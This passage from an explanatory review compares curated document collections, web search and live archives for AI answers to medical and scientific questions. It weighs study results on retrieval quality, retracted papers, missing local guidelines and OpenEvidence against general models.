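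The Swedish benchmark has a cleaner design because the model stayed the same. Moëll and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash multiple-choice questions from the Swedish exam for doctors. It scored 52.15% without retrieval and 65.57% with it, and the pass mark is 60%. They advise caution because they made the benchmark themselves, so they knew what kinds of questions it asked and could add documents that answered them. In their view, the experiment doesn't show that retrieval improves medical understanding or makes a model safe for clinical use.

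The two scores also seem to come from different sets of questions. The test with retrieval covered 488 questions, and its score of 65.57% corresponds to 320 correct answers. The score without retrieval, 52.15%, corresponds to 279 correct answers out of the full 535 questions, but to no whole number out of 488. Even if the model got all 47 omitted questions wrong without retrieval, the gain on the other 488 would still be about 8 points. Some of that gain may come from better formatting, because the benchmark rejected any reply that departed from the required format, even if it only left out the letter of the chosen option.

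Using a stronger model raised the score far more than adding retrieval did. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.66% on the same exam without retrieval. A good model can answer most exam questions without looking anything up, so a database should help more with questions about a local guideline or a recent trial.

The atrial fibrillation study found no overall gain. Makino and colleagues collected questions from patients about exercise, diet and other habits. They compared answers from GPT-4 using their own database, GPT-4 using abstracts from PubMed, GPT-4o with a simple prompt, and a heart-rhythm specialist who could use the internet. Five other specialists rated the answers to 20 questions without knowing who or what had written them.

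| Source of the answers | Agreed with scientific consensus | Contained incorrect content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the curated database | 67% | 29% |
| GPT-4 with PubMed abstracts | 62% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 12% |
| Specialist | 80% | 23% |

The curated database did better than GPT-4o only on diet, where 75% of its ratings agreed with consensus, compared with 60% for GPT-4o, but that comparison is based on four questions. On general lifestyle, agreement was 57% for the curated database and 93% for GPT-4o. Makino and colleagues conclude that retrieval suppressed hallucinations, which is hard to reconcile with its higher rate of incorrect content.

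Several differences besides the database could explain these results. GPT-4o is a newer model than GPT-4. It answered in Japanese, whereas the retrieval systems answered in English and a program translated their replies. The instructions for the curated system also told GPT-4 to use only the retrieved text, so information missing from one review article could also be missing from the answer. It is also unclear whether GPT-4o worked without the web. The methods section describes only a prompt, but the discussion attributes some of GPT-4o's weaknesses to searching the internet. If it did search, the curated system performed worse than a model using the open web.

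### Performance inside the collection

Studies with no outside comparison can still show whether a system uses its own documents well. Zhang and colleagues created their heart-failure questions by giving GPT-3.5 pages of the website and asking it to write what patients and carers might ask. The questions were a good test of whether the search finds the right page, but they could not show how many of patients' real questions the website covers, since most of them came with an answer from the site.

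The diabetes study used questions from earlier research instead, and two endocrinologists judged the answers together. They rated 30 of the 32 answers that cited a document as fully appropriate, but only 6 of the 12 in which the chatbot fell back on general knowledge. One of those 12 described insulin pumps as devices that patients adjust by hand, which is no longer true of most pumps.

The gap between 94% and 50% doesn't measure the effect of the documents, because questions that three standard documents fail to answer may be less common or harder to answer well. Kelly and colleagues took their 44 questions from a set of 70 in an earlier study, in which clinicians had found 98.5% of ChatGPT's answers appropriate without any added documents. In the new study, 36 of the 44 answers (82%) were fully appropriate, and 43 (98%) were at least partly appropriate. The reviewers and rating scales differed,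 so the two studies can't be compared closely, but they give no sign that the documents made the answers more accurate. The documents did clearly add a page that a patient could check.

A chatbot can misread even a good document. One of the professional guides mentioned, in brackets, a condition in which blood sugar is very high but the body produces few ketones. The chatbot confused it with diabetic ketoacidosis, which always involves ketones, although it cited the correct page. To notice the mistake, a reader would have had to know the difference or read the original sentence closely.

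### Comparisons that include web search

The 2024 Almanac study was larger than the first and tested Almanac against stronger systems. Eight board-certified clinicians and two other health practitioners compared its answers with those of ChatGPT-4, Bing and Bard on 314 questions from nine specialties. Almanac did significantly better on factuality, completeness, resistance to adversarial prompts and user preference, on which it had done worse in 2023. Bing's chatbot searched the web at the time, so the result is some evidence that selected sources help. But the systems also differed in their language models, instructions and search methods, any of which could account for part of the difference.

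OpenScholar applies the same idea to scientific literature in general. Researchers at the University of Washington, the non-profit institute Ai2 and other institutions built it to answer questions that require several papers. The system drafts an answer from passages it retrieves, then writes up to three comments on the draft. If a comment identifies something missing, the system searches again before revising. Finally, it checks that its claims have citations. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) announced the OpenScholar paper's acceptance by *Nature* in February 2026.

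OpenScholar also searches beyond its fixed collection. It looks up abstracts through Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, and runs a web search limited to academic platforms such as arXiv and PubMed. Combining a curated corpus with a trusted-site list lets it find papers that appeared after the collection's last update. For the dementia question, it could find last month's trial without also retrieving news stories about it.

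Asai and colleagues tested OpenScholar on 2,967 questions written by experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. Without retrieval, 78% to 90% of GPT-4o's citations were made up, whereas OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts. Adding the OpenScholar procedure to GPT-4o improved its correctness by 12%. This second comparison keeps the model the same, but like the first, it uses a baseline without retrieval.

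In the comparison closest to the open web, a small OpenScholar model with 8 billion parameters scored 10% higher than Perplexity Pro for correctness. As with Almanac, the two systems differed in much more than their sources. OpenScholar's extra rounds of searching and revision could have improved its answers with any source pool, and questions about scientific literature suit a collection of scientific papers. According to Nature Asia's *コンピューターサイエンス:人工知能を活用した科学文献のレビューの改善* (2026), OpenScholar is 6.1% ahead of GPT-4o in the final version of the paper and 5.5% ahead of PaperQA2, another system for searching scientific literature. The small margin over PaperQA2 suggests that any system that searches papers may get much of the benefit.

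Scientists also compared OpenScholar's answers with expert-written ones. They preferred the answers from OpenScholar's small model 51% of the time and those from its GPT-4o version 70% of the time, compared with about 31% for GPT-4o without retrieval. Length may have helped, since the two versions' answers averaged 706 and 1,447 words while the experts' averaged 424, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*. The OpenScholar paper attributes the preference mainly to the answers' greater breadth and depth, which are an advantage in a literature review but don't show that each claim is more likely to be true.

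OpenScholar's selection rule offers limited protection against bad papers. The *Cureus* article that cited bixonimania could have entered a collection built under the same rule before the journal retracted it.

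## What curated databases miss and get wrong

A collection free of bad documents produces good answers only if it contains an up-to-date document on the question, the search finds the right passage, and the model uses it. When one of these conditions isn't met, the system can do worse than the same model without a database.

### Finding the right passage

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) evaluated the search separately from the models' use of its results. GPT-4o and a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered 200 questions with and without retrieval. Half the questions came from real patients and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The collection held PubMed articles, clinical guidelines, medical textbooks and peer-reviewed teaching articles, but also Wikipedia, so it was broader than a strictly curated corpus.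 Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgements about the passages and answers.

The search returned 16 passages for each question. The experts checked each passage against a list of statements that a correct answer had to include, and counted it as relevant if it supported at least one, even partly. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions got no relevant passage. Together, the 16 passages covered 33% of the required statements. Coverage was 40% for patients' questions and 26% for exam questions, probably because the long case histories in exam questions make it harder to search for the main point.

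Some of the missing statements may not have been in the collection, but the search seems to be the larger cause. In a later test on other exam questions, Kim and colleagues had the model write a first answer, which they used as the search query. The share of passages from the same collection that their filtering model classified as relevant rose from 13% to 32%.

When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned text about the comic-book villain Poison Ivy, and Llama 3.1 described the character. A purely medical collection would have prevented that mistake, but it would not have prevented an error about the safest dose of the painkiller Advil. Several retrieved studies had used 400 mg as a standard dose for other purposes, and GPT-4o told the patient that 400 mg was the safest amount.

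Writing their own search queries causes a further problem for research agents. *SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with about 200,000 papers from four fields. In one set of 600 short questions, each described a single paper by details such as its number of authors, a value in a figure and the references it shared with another paper. Another 600 asked for background reading on a research topic. The table shows results for one agent, DR Tulu, with different search tools. For background reading, the score is the share of relevant papers found, with extra weight for the most relevant.

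| Search tool | Short questions answered correctly | Background papers found |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 42.0% | 17.4% |
| Collection, keyword search | 81.2% | 30.7% |
| Collection, gte-Qwen embedding model | 63.0% | 33.0% |
| Collection, ReasonIR embedding model | 49.3% | 26.2% |

The web's low score is weak evidence against web search, because Hu and colleagues built the collection around the papers that answered the questions. The web figure for short questions is also uncertain, since the scores for the four fields average 47%. The differences between the three ways of searching the collection are more informative. All three could have returned every answer, but with ReasonIR the agent found fewer than half of them despite searching repeatedly, while keyword search worked well on the same papers.

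DR Tulu tends to write strings of keywords, which suit a keyword index, but developers trained the embedding models on ordinary sentences. In one case, the agent wanted a paper that used physics-informed heuristics. ReasonIR returned papers with "physics-informed" in their titles, so the agent emphasized the phrase in its next queries and got results even further from the right paper. In the heart-failure study, where the queries were full questions in everyday language, a biomedical embedding model easily beat keyword search. Hu and colleagues also gave each paper a single vector, which probably blurred the details needed to answer their questions. Developers therefore need to test a search tool with the agent that will use it.

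The researchers improved the keyword search by adding publication details and eight keywords to the start of each paper. With five results per search, this raised accuracy on short questions from 75.8% to 84.0%, while the embedding models gained less than two points. The agent's own ability also mattered a lot. GPT-5 answered 71.7% of the short questions correctly using ordinary web search, more than DR Tulu did with either embedding model.

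### Using the passage

A model may fail to use a relevant passage it receives. In the study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o cited 49% of the relevant passages it received and Llama 3.1 cited 28%. More than half of the retrieved passages each model cited were irrelevant. Having real documents also did not stop Llama 3.1 from inventing references. It added many of its own, and the researchers could not verify 77% of them.

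With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were entirely correct fell from 68% to 62%, a drop of 12 answers out of 200. Llama 3.1 fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The experts agreed only moderately about which statements were correct, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. On the full set of exam questions that the sample came from, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 70.5% for GPT-4o and from 49.4% to 45.8% for Llama 3.1. Retrieval clearly didn't help here and probably did some harm to the smaller model.

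It did help when every step worked. The table shows how many of the necessary statements GPT-4o included in its answers, depending on what happened to the supporting passage.

| Supporting passage | Included without retrieval | Included with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Found and cited | 68.2% | 71.7% |
| Found but not cited | 65.3% | 60.6% |
| Not found | 64.2% | 62.1% |

When the search missed a statement, the model became less likely to supply it from memory, perhaps because the other passages distracted it. The threshold used earlier for site lists gives a rough idea of how good the search has to be. With a gain g of 3.5 points when the model cites a supporting passage and a loss l of 2.1 points when the search finds none, retrieval improves completeness only if the share q of statements with a cited passage satisfies:

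q > l / (l + g) = 2.1 / (2.1 + 3.5) ≈ 38%

The search covered 33% of the statements. For Llama 3.1, which gained 6.4 points and lost 6.5, the threshold is about 50%. These thresholds exclude statements whose passages the model found but did not cite. GPT-4o had some of these, and including them would raise its threshold further.

Kim and colleagues tested two fixes on five sets of multiple-choice questions. One was a filter, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on the experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages. The other used the model's first answer as a new query. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, retrieving 32 passages lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy from 67.2% to 63.6%, and adding both fixes raised it to 74.0%. The paper's largest gain was 12 points, on a set called MedMCQA, but plain retrieval of 32 passages had already produced 9 of those points.

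GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the two hardest sets and nothing on the other three, where it already scored between 86% and 93% without retrieval. Both models are now old. Newer ones are probably better at selecting passages, but they can also answer more medical questions without retrieval, so a database adds less on standard exam questions. It should be more useful for questions about a local guideline or a trial published last month, which these exams don't test.

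### Retracted papers

A database can also return a paper that a journal has since retracted. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested how nine free AI tools handled 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and five of the most recent. Between June and September 2025, they asked each tool to give an overview of each paper's topic, list relevant articles, summarise the paper, say whether it had been retracted and explain why. A tool's handling of a paper counted as correct only if it got all five tasks right.

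ChatGPT 5 did best, handling 8 of the 15 papers correctly, followed by Claude with 7. The other general tools handled between 4 and 6 correctly, and three tools made for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, handled none. The gap was smaller for topic overviews, where the research tools presented 6 to 8 of the retracted papers without a warning, compared with 6 each for Claude and Perplexity and 2 or 3 for the remaining general tools. The researchers tested OpenEvidence separately because it covered only some of the papers. It did well on overviews but was poor at identifying retractions.

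Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several research tools rely on static databases that don't regularly synchronise with PubMed or Crossmark, a service that shows whether a publisher has corrected or retracted a paper, though they acknowledge that their test can't establish the cause. Old databases can't be the whole explanation, because the tools did as badly on long-retracted papers as on recently retracted ones. The sample included Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking a vaccine to autism, which *The Lancet* retracted in 2010, so a database would have to be 15 years out of date to miss the retraction. Some tools may store the paper without its retraction status, or have the status and not show it to the model.

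General models may also have learned about famous retractions from news coverage in their training data, which would not help with an obscure trial of a blood-pressure drug. The sample was small, 13 of the papers were medical, and paid versions may have done better. The scoring was also strict. An answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without saying it had been retracted counted as wrong. The companies may have fixed some of these faults since 2025.

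Developers can look up each cited paper in Crossref's records or PubMed's retraction notices just before the system answers. This check would find a retraction of the dementia trial even if the collection had not changed for a year. It would not correct publication bias, because unpublished null results have no record to look up.

### Documents outside the collection

Some questions need documents that curators never included. In *Promise or Precaution* (Benjamin, Masters and colleagues, 2026), 11 clinicians in six countries put ten common cases to OpenEvidence in June and July 2025, naming their hospital and country in each query. They rated 88% of the answers as completely or almost entirely accurate, but most of the references came from the United States and none from the Global South. The answer to a query from Kenya about a feverish child did not mention malaria, and the answer to a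 Canadian query about chest pain did not cite the Canadian heart society's guidelines.

An answer can be accurate in everything it includes and still leave out the most likely disease. OpenEvidence may have made such omissions because its index lacked local guidelines or because its search ignored the country in the query. The study was small, with 80 ratings by clinicians who were also its authors. It didn't test any other system, so a general model with web search might have made the same omissions.

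Papers and guidelines are the wrong kind of source for other questions. *MedBrowseComp* (Chen, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) contains 605 questions about 121 trials of treatments for cancer and blood diseases, some requiring up to five steps. One question gave a trial's registry number and asked which drug in the better treatment began with E, which company had most recently won US approval for it, and what that company's shares cost when the market opened on the day of that approval.

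| Information | Where to find it |
|---|---|
| A trial's start date | ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry |
| The paper that reports the trial | PubMed |
| The end of a drug's patent or exclusive marketing rights | The Orange Book, the US drug regulator's list of approved drugs |
| The company's share price | Financial market data |

A corpus of papers could mislead an agent about facts that are recorded in a registry. In one run, an agent looking for a trial's start date copied September 2006 from a paper, although the registry gave May 2005. Open web access doesn't by itself lead an agent to the right source. One deep research system, asked when a drug's exclusive rights ended, relied on press releases and news items instead of the Orange Book. It either gave the date of first approval or reported that the information was unavailable.

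In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 got 25.5 of 50 questions right as a deep research system and 19 with ordinary search. These scores are a poor guide to present systems, but they show that repeated searching helps. Most of these questions need up-to-date official records, so an agent could answer them from a short list of databases without searching the whole web. For the dementia question, the trial registry would show whether a trial had finished without publishing its results. A collection of published papers could not show this reliably.

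### OpenEvidence against general models

Several studies have compared OpenEvidence, a curated product that many doctors use, with general models. Hajj, Mdaihly and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating ChatGPT-4o and OpenEvidence for Structural Heart Disease Support*, asked both systems 15 questions about new treatments for a leaking tricuspid heart valve. Two cardiologists, who didn't know which system had written each answer, rated 10 of ChatGPT-4o's answers fully accurate and 2 inaccurate. They rated 4 of OpenEvidence's fully accurate and 8 inaccurate. The researchers had no validated scoring guide, and some questions were near-duplicates. For example, two concerned the same pressure reading after a valve replacement, so one misunderstanding could count twice.

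*Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* (Kremer, Langballe and colleagues, 2026) tested the three systems on 60 case descriptions, many of rare diseases. OpenEvidence's first suggestion was correct in 35.0% of cases, compared with 26.7% for ChatGPT-5 Thinking and 23.3% for Prof. Valmed, a certified medical product that also retrieves documents. No difference between any two systems was statistically significant. The correct diagnosis was among the first five suggestions in 58.3% of cases for ChatGPT-5 Thinking and 56.7% for OpenEvidence.

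Two larger studies in June 2026 reached opposite conclusions. Researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, another medical product. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, the general models also did better on 100 questions that physicians asked in practice. Twelve clinicians rated those answers and placed the two medical products at about the level of Google's AI search summaries.

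Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 US physicians compare pairs of answers in their own specialties. The questions included 620 that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. The general models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and, as in the other study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all three could search the web. The main measure was the win difference, where N is the number of comparisons:

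win difference = (wins − losses) / N

| Study and measure | OpenEvidence | Best general model |
|---|---|---|
| Hajj and colleagues, fully accurate answers | 27% | 67% (ChatGPT-4o) |
| Kremer and colleagues, first diagnosis correct | 35.0% | 26.7% (ChatGPT-5 Thinking) |
| NYU and Texas study, exam questions correct | 89.6% | 97.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| NYU and Texas study, HealthBench score out of 100 | 62.6 | 88 (GPT-5.2) |
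| Feng and colleagues, win difference for accuracy | +24.7 points | −1.5 points (Claude Opus 4.8) |

Both large studies have weaknesses that favoured the winner. Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* reports that peer reviewers of the NYU and Texas study objected that general models may have seen the answers to the standard tests during training. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged a conflict of interest, saying the researchers had sought access to its system to build a competing product. The researchers stand by their results and disclosures.

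In the study that OpenEvidence won, the company supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians, although the authors have no affiliation with it and analysed the data themselves. Of the 12,000 physicians it emailed, 1.2% completed the evaluation. In the main analysis, the physicians judged the quality of each answer's sources without seeing its citations. OpenEvidence still ranked first when citations were visible, and among physicians who had no account with it.

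The choice of questions may explain part of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues took their real questions from OpenEvidence, and they report that the NYU and Texas researchers took their 100 from a hospital version of ChatGPT. Each kind of system did better on questions from its own users, perhaps because doctors bring different problems to each tool. Spichak quotes a doctor who looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes difficult cases to a general model.

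That can't explain the studies' opposite results on HealthBench, a public test that both used. The first study had AI models score each answer, while the second had physicians choose between two answers. Automated scoring may have favoured general models, since Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own answers. But in their tests AI judges generally agreed with physicians that OpenEvidence was best, so the choice of judges probably isn't the whole explanation either.

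### Separating the collection from the model

None of these comparisons shows whether a curated collection gives better answers than the web, because the products differ in more than their sources. OpenEvidence has not disclosed its model, so nobody outside the company can separate the model's effect from that of the sources. The model's effect can easily be the largest. In an earlier test on the same 60 rheumatology cases, ChatGPT-4o's first diagnosis was correct 40.0% of the time, 13 points above ChatGPT-5 Thinking. The gap between ChatGPT-5 Thinking and OpenEvidence was smaller, at 8 points. OpenEvidence's neurology score, which was close to those of the stronger Perplexity models on the open web, is hard to interpret for the same reason.

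A good collection may help less with diagnosing a rare disease from symptoms than with answering a question about a drug dose, because the system must identify the disease as a possibility before it can search for the right paper. A fair test would change only the documents and include questions that the collection doesn't cover. Even this would measure only the quality of answers, and Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher interviewed by Spichak, sees too little evidence that any of these systems improves patients' health.

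### Searching a live archive

Developers can avoid some of the faults of a fixed collection by searching a maintained archive directly. *EMBL AI LIBRARIAN* (2026) describes such a system from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory and other institutions. The system searches Europe PMC, a life-sciences archive with about 41 million PubMed abstracts and 12 million full-text articles. It keeps no copy of the archive, so a new paper becomes available as soon as Europe PMC adds it.

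Librarian uses a language model to turn the question into up to seven searches with different names for the same gene, drug or disease. Each search returns up to 50 papers. A keyword method then ranks the paragraphs of each full-text paper, and the language model picks out the sentences that answer the question. The model returns only the sentences' ID numbers and the software copies the original wording, so the model can't turn "may lower the risk" into "lowers the risk" at this stage. A copied sentence could still lose important context, such as that the finding applies only to patients under 75.

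In a test on questions that require reading full biology papers, GPT-5.4 scored about 8 points higher with Librarian than with web search. This tests the sources more directly than the OpenEvidence comparisons do, because the same model answered in both conditions. But Librarian also added a second model to plan searches and select evidence, which might have improved results from the web too. The questions also suited an archive of biology papers, and Librarian's developers ran the test.

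Librarian also did better than other searches of the scientific literature. *ProClaim*, an agent that checks biological claims, agreed with experts on 75% of 419 claims when it searched PubMed and Semantic Scholar, and on 80% when it used Librarian. When the same model wrote literature summaries, its citation scores were 4 to 11 points higher with Librarian than with a keyword search of the OpenScholar collection. The gains could come from newer papers, better queries or more careful selection of evidence.

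Europe PMC also includes 1.2 million preprints, and it doesn't check whether the findings in its journal articles are correct. Using a live archive makes outdated copies less of a problem, but it would still include many weak studies. For medical advice, developers could exclude or label preprints and check whether a paper has been retracted before using it.

### A curated collection first, then the web

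Another mixed design searches a curated collection first and turns to the web only when the collection has no good answer. It labels web results so the user can treat them with more caution. For the dementia question, the system might cite a guideline from its collection and add last month's trial under a separate heading.

Several existing systems contain parts of this design:

| Design | Example | Test |
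|---|---|---|
| Live search of an archive | Librarian | Same answering model with web search, about 8 points lower |
| Fixed collection plus academic websites | OpenScholar | Whole system compared with rivals that used other models |
| Fixed collection, then web search if documents score badly | Corrective RAG | Up to 3 points better than plain RAG in one reproduction |
| Fixed collection, then the model's own knowledge with a warning | Diabetes chatbot | No rival system |

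The diabetes chatbot gives some support for labels, since its warning marked the weaker answers. That doesn't show how labels would work for web pages, or whether patients would pay attention to them.

How well the whole design works depends on the system noticing when its collection is inadequate. Suppose the collection covers a share q of questions and gives correct answers to a share a of them. For the rest, the system notices the gap with probability r and uses the web, which gives a share w of correct answers. If it doesn't notice, it gets a share m right:

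accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × (r × w + (1 − r) × m)

In a hypothetical example, a curated collection covers 70% of questions, and the system answers 90% of those correctly. On the rest, its accuracy is 75% when it detects the gap and searches the web, and 50% when it doesn't. Overall accuracy is then 85.5% if the system detects every gap, about 82% if it detects half, and 78% if it detects none. Using the web for every question would give 75%.

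In practice, it is difficult for a system to detect when its collection lacks an answer. Kim and colleagues' GPT-4o filter, which had no special training, recognised only 32% of relevant passages, so a system that relied on it would often search the web when its collection already had the answer. Their Llama 3.1 filter, trained on experts' judgements, recognised 66%, but 41% of the passages it kept were irrelevant, which could prevent a system from detecting that the answer was missing.

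Outdated documents are even harder to detect, because they still match the question. If the collection contains a trial in which the blood-pressure drug protected against dementia, the search will give it a high score even after a newer trial has contradicted it, so the system won't search the web. Developers would need a second trigger, such as searching for newer trials whenever the highest-scoring document is more than a year old.
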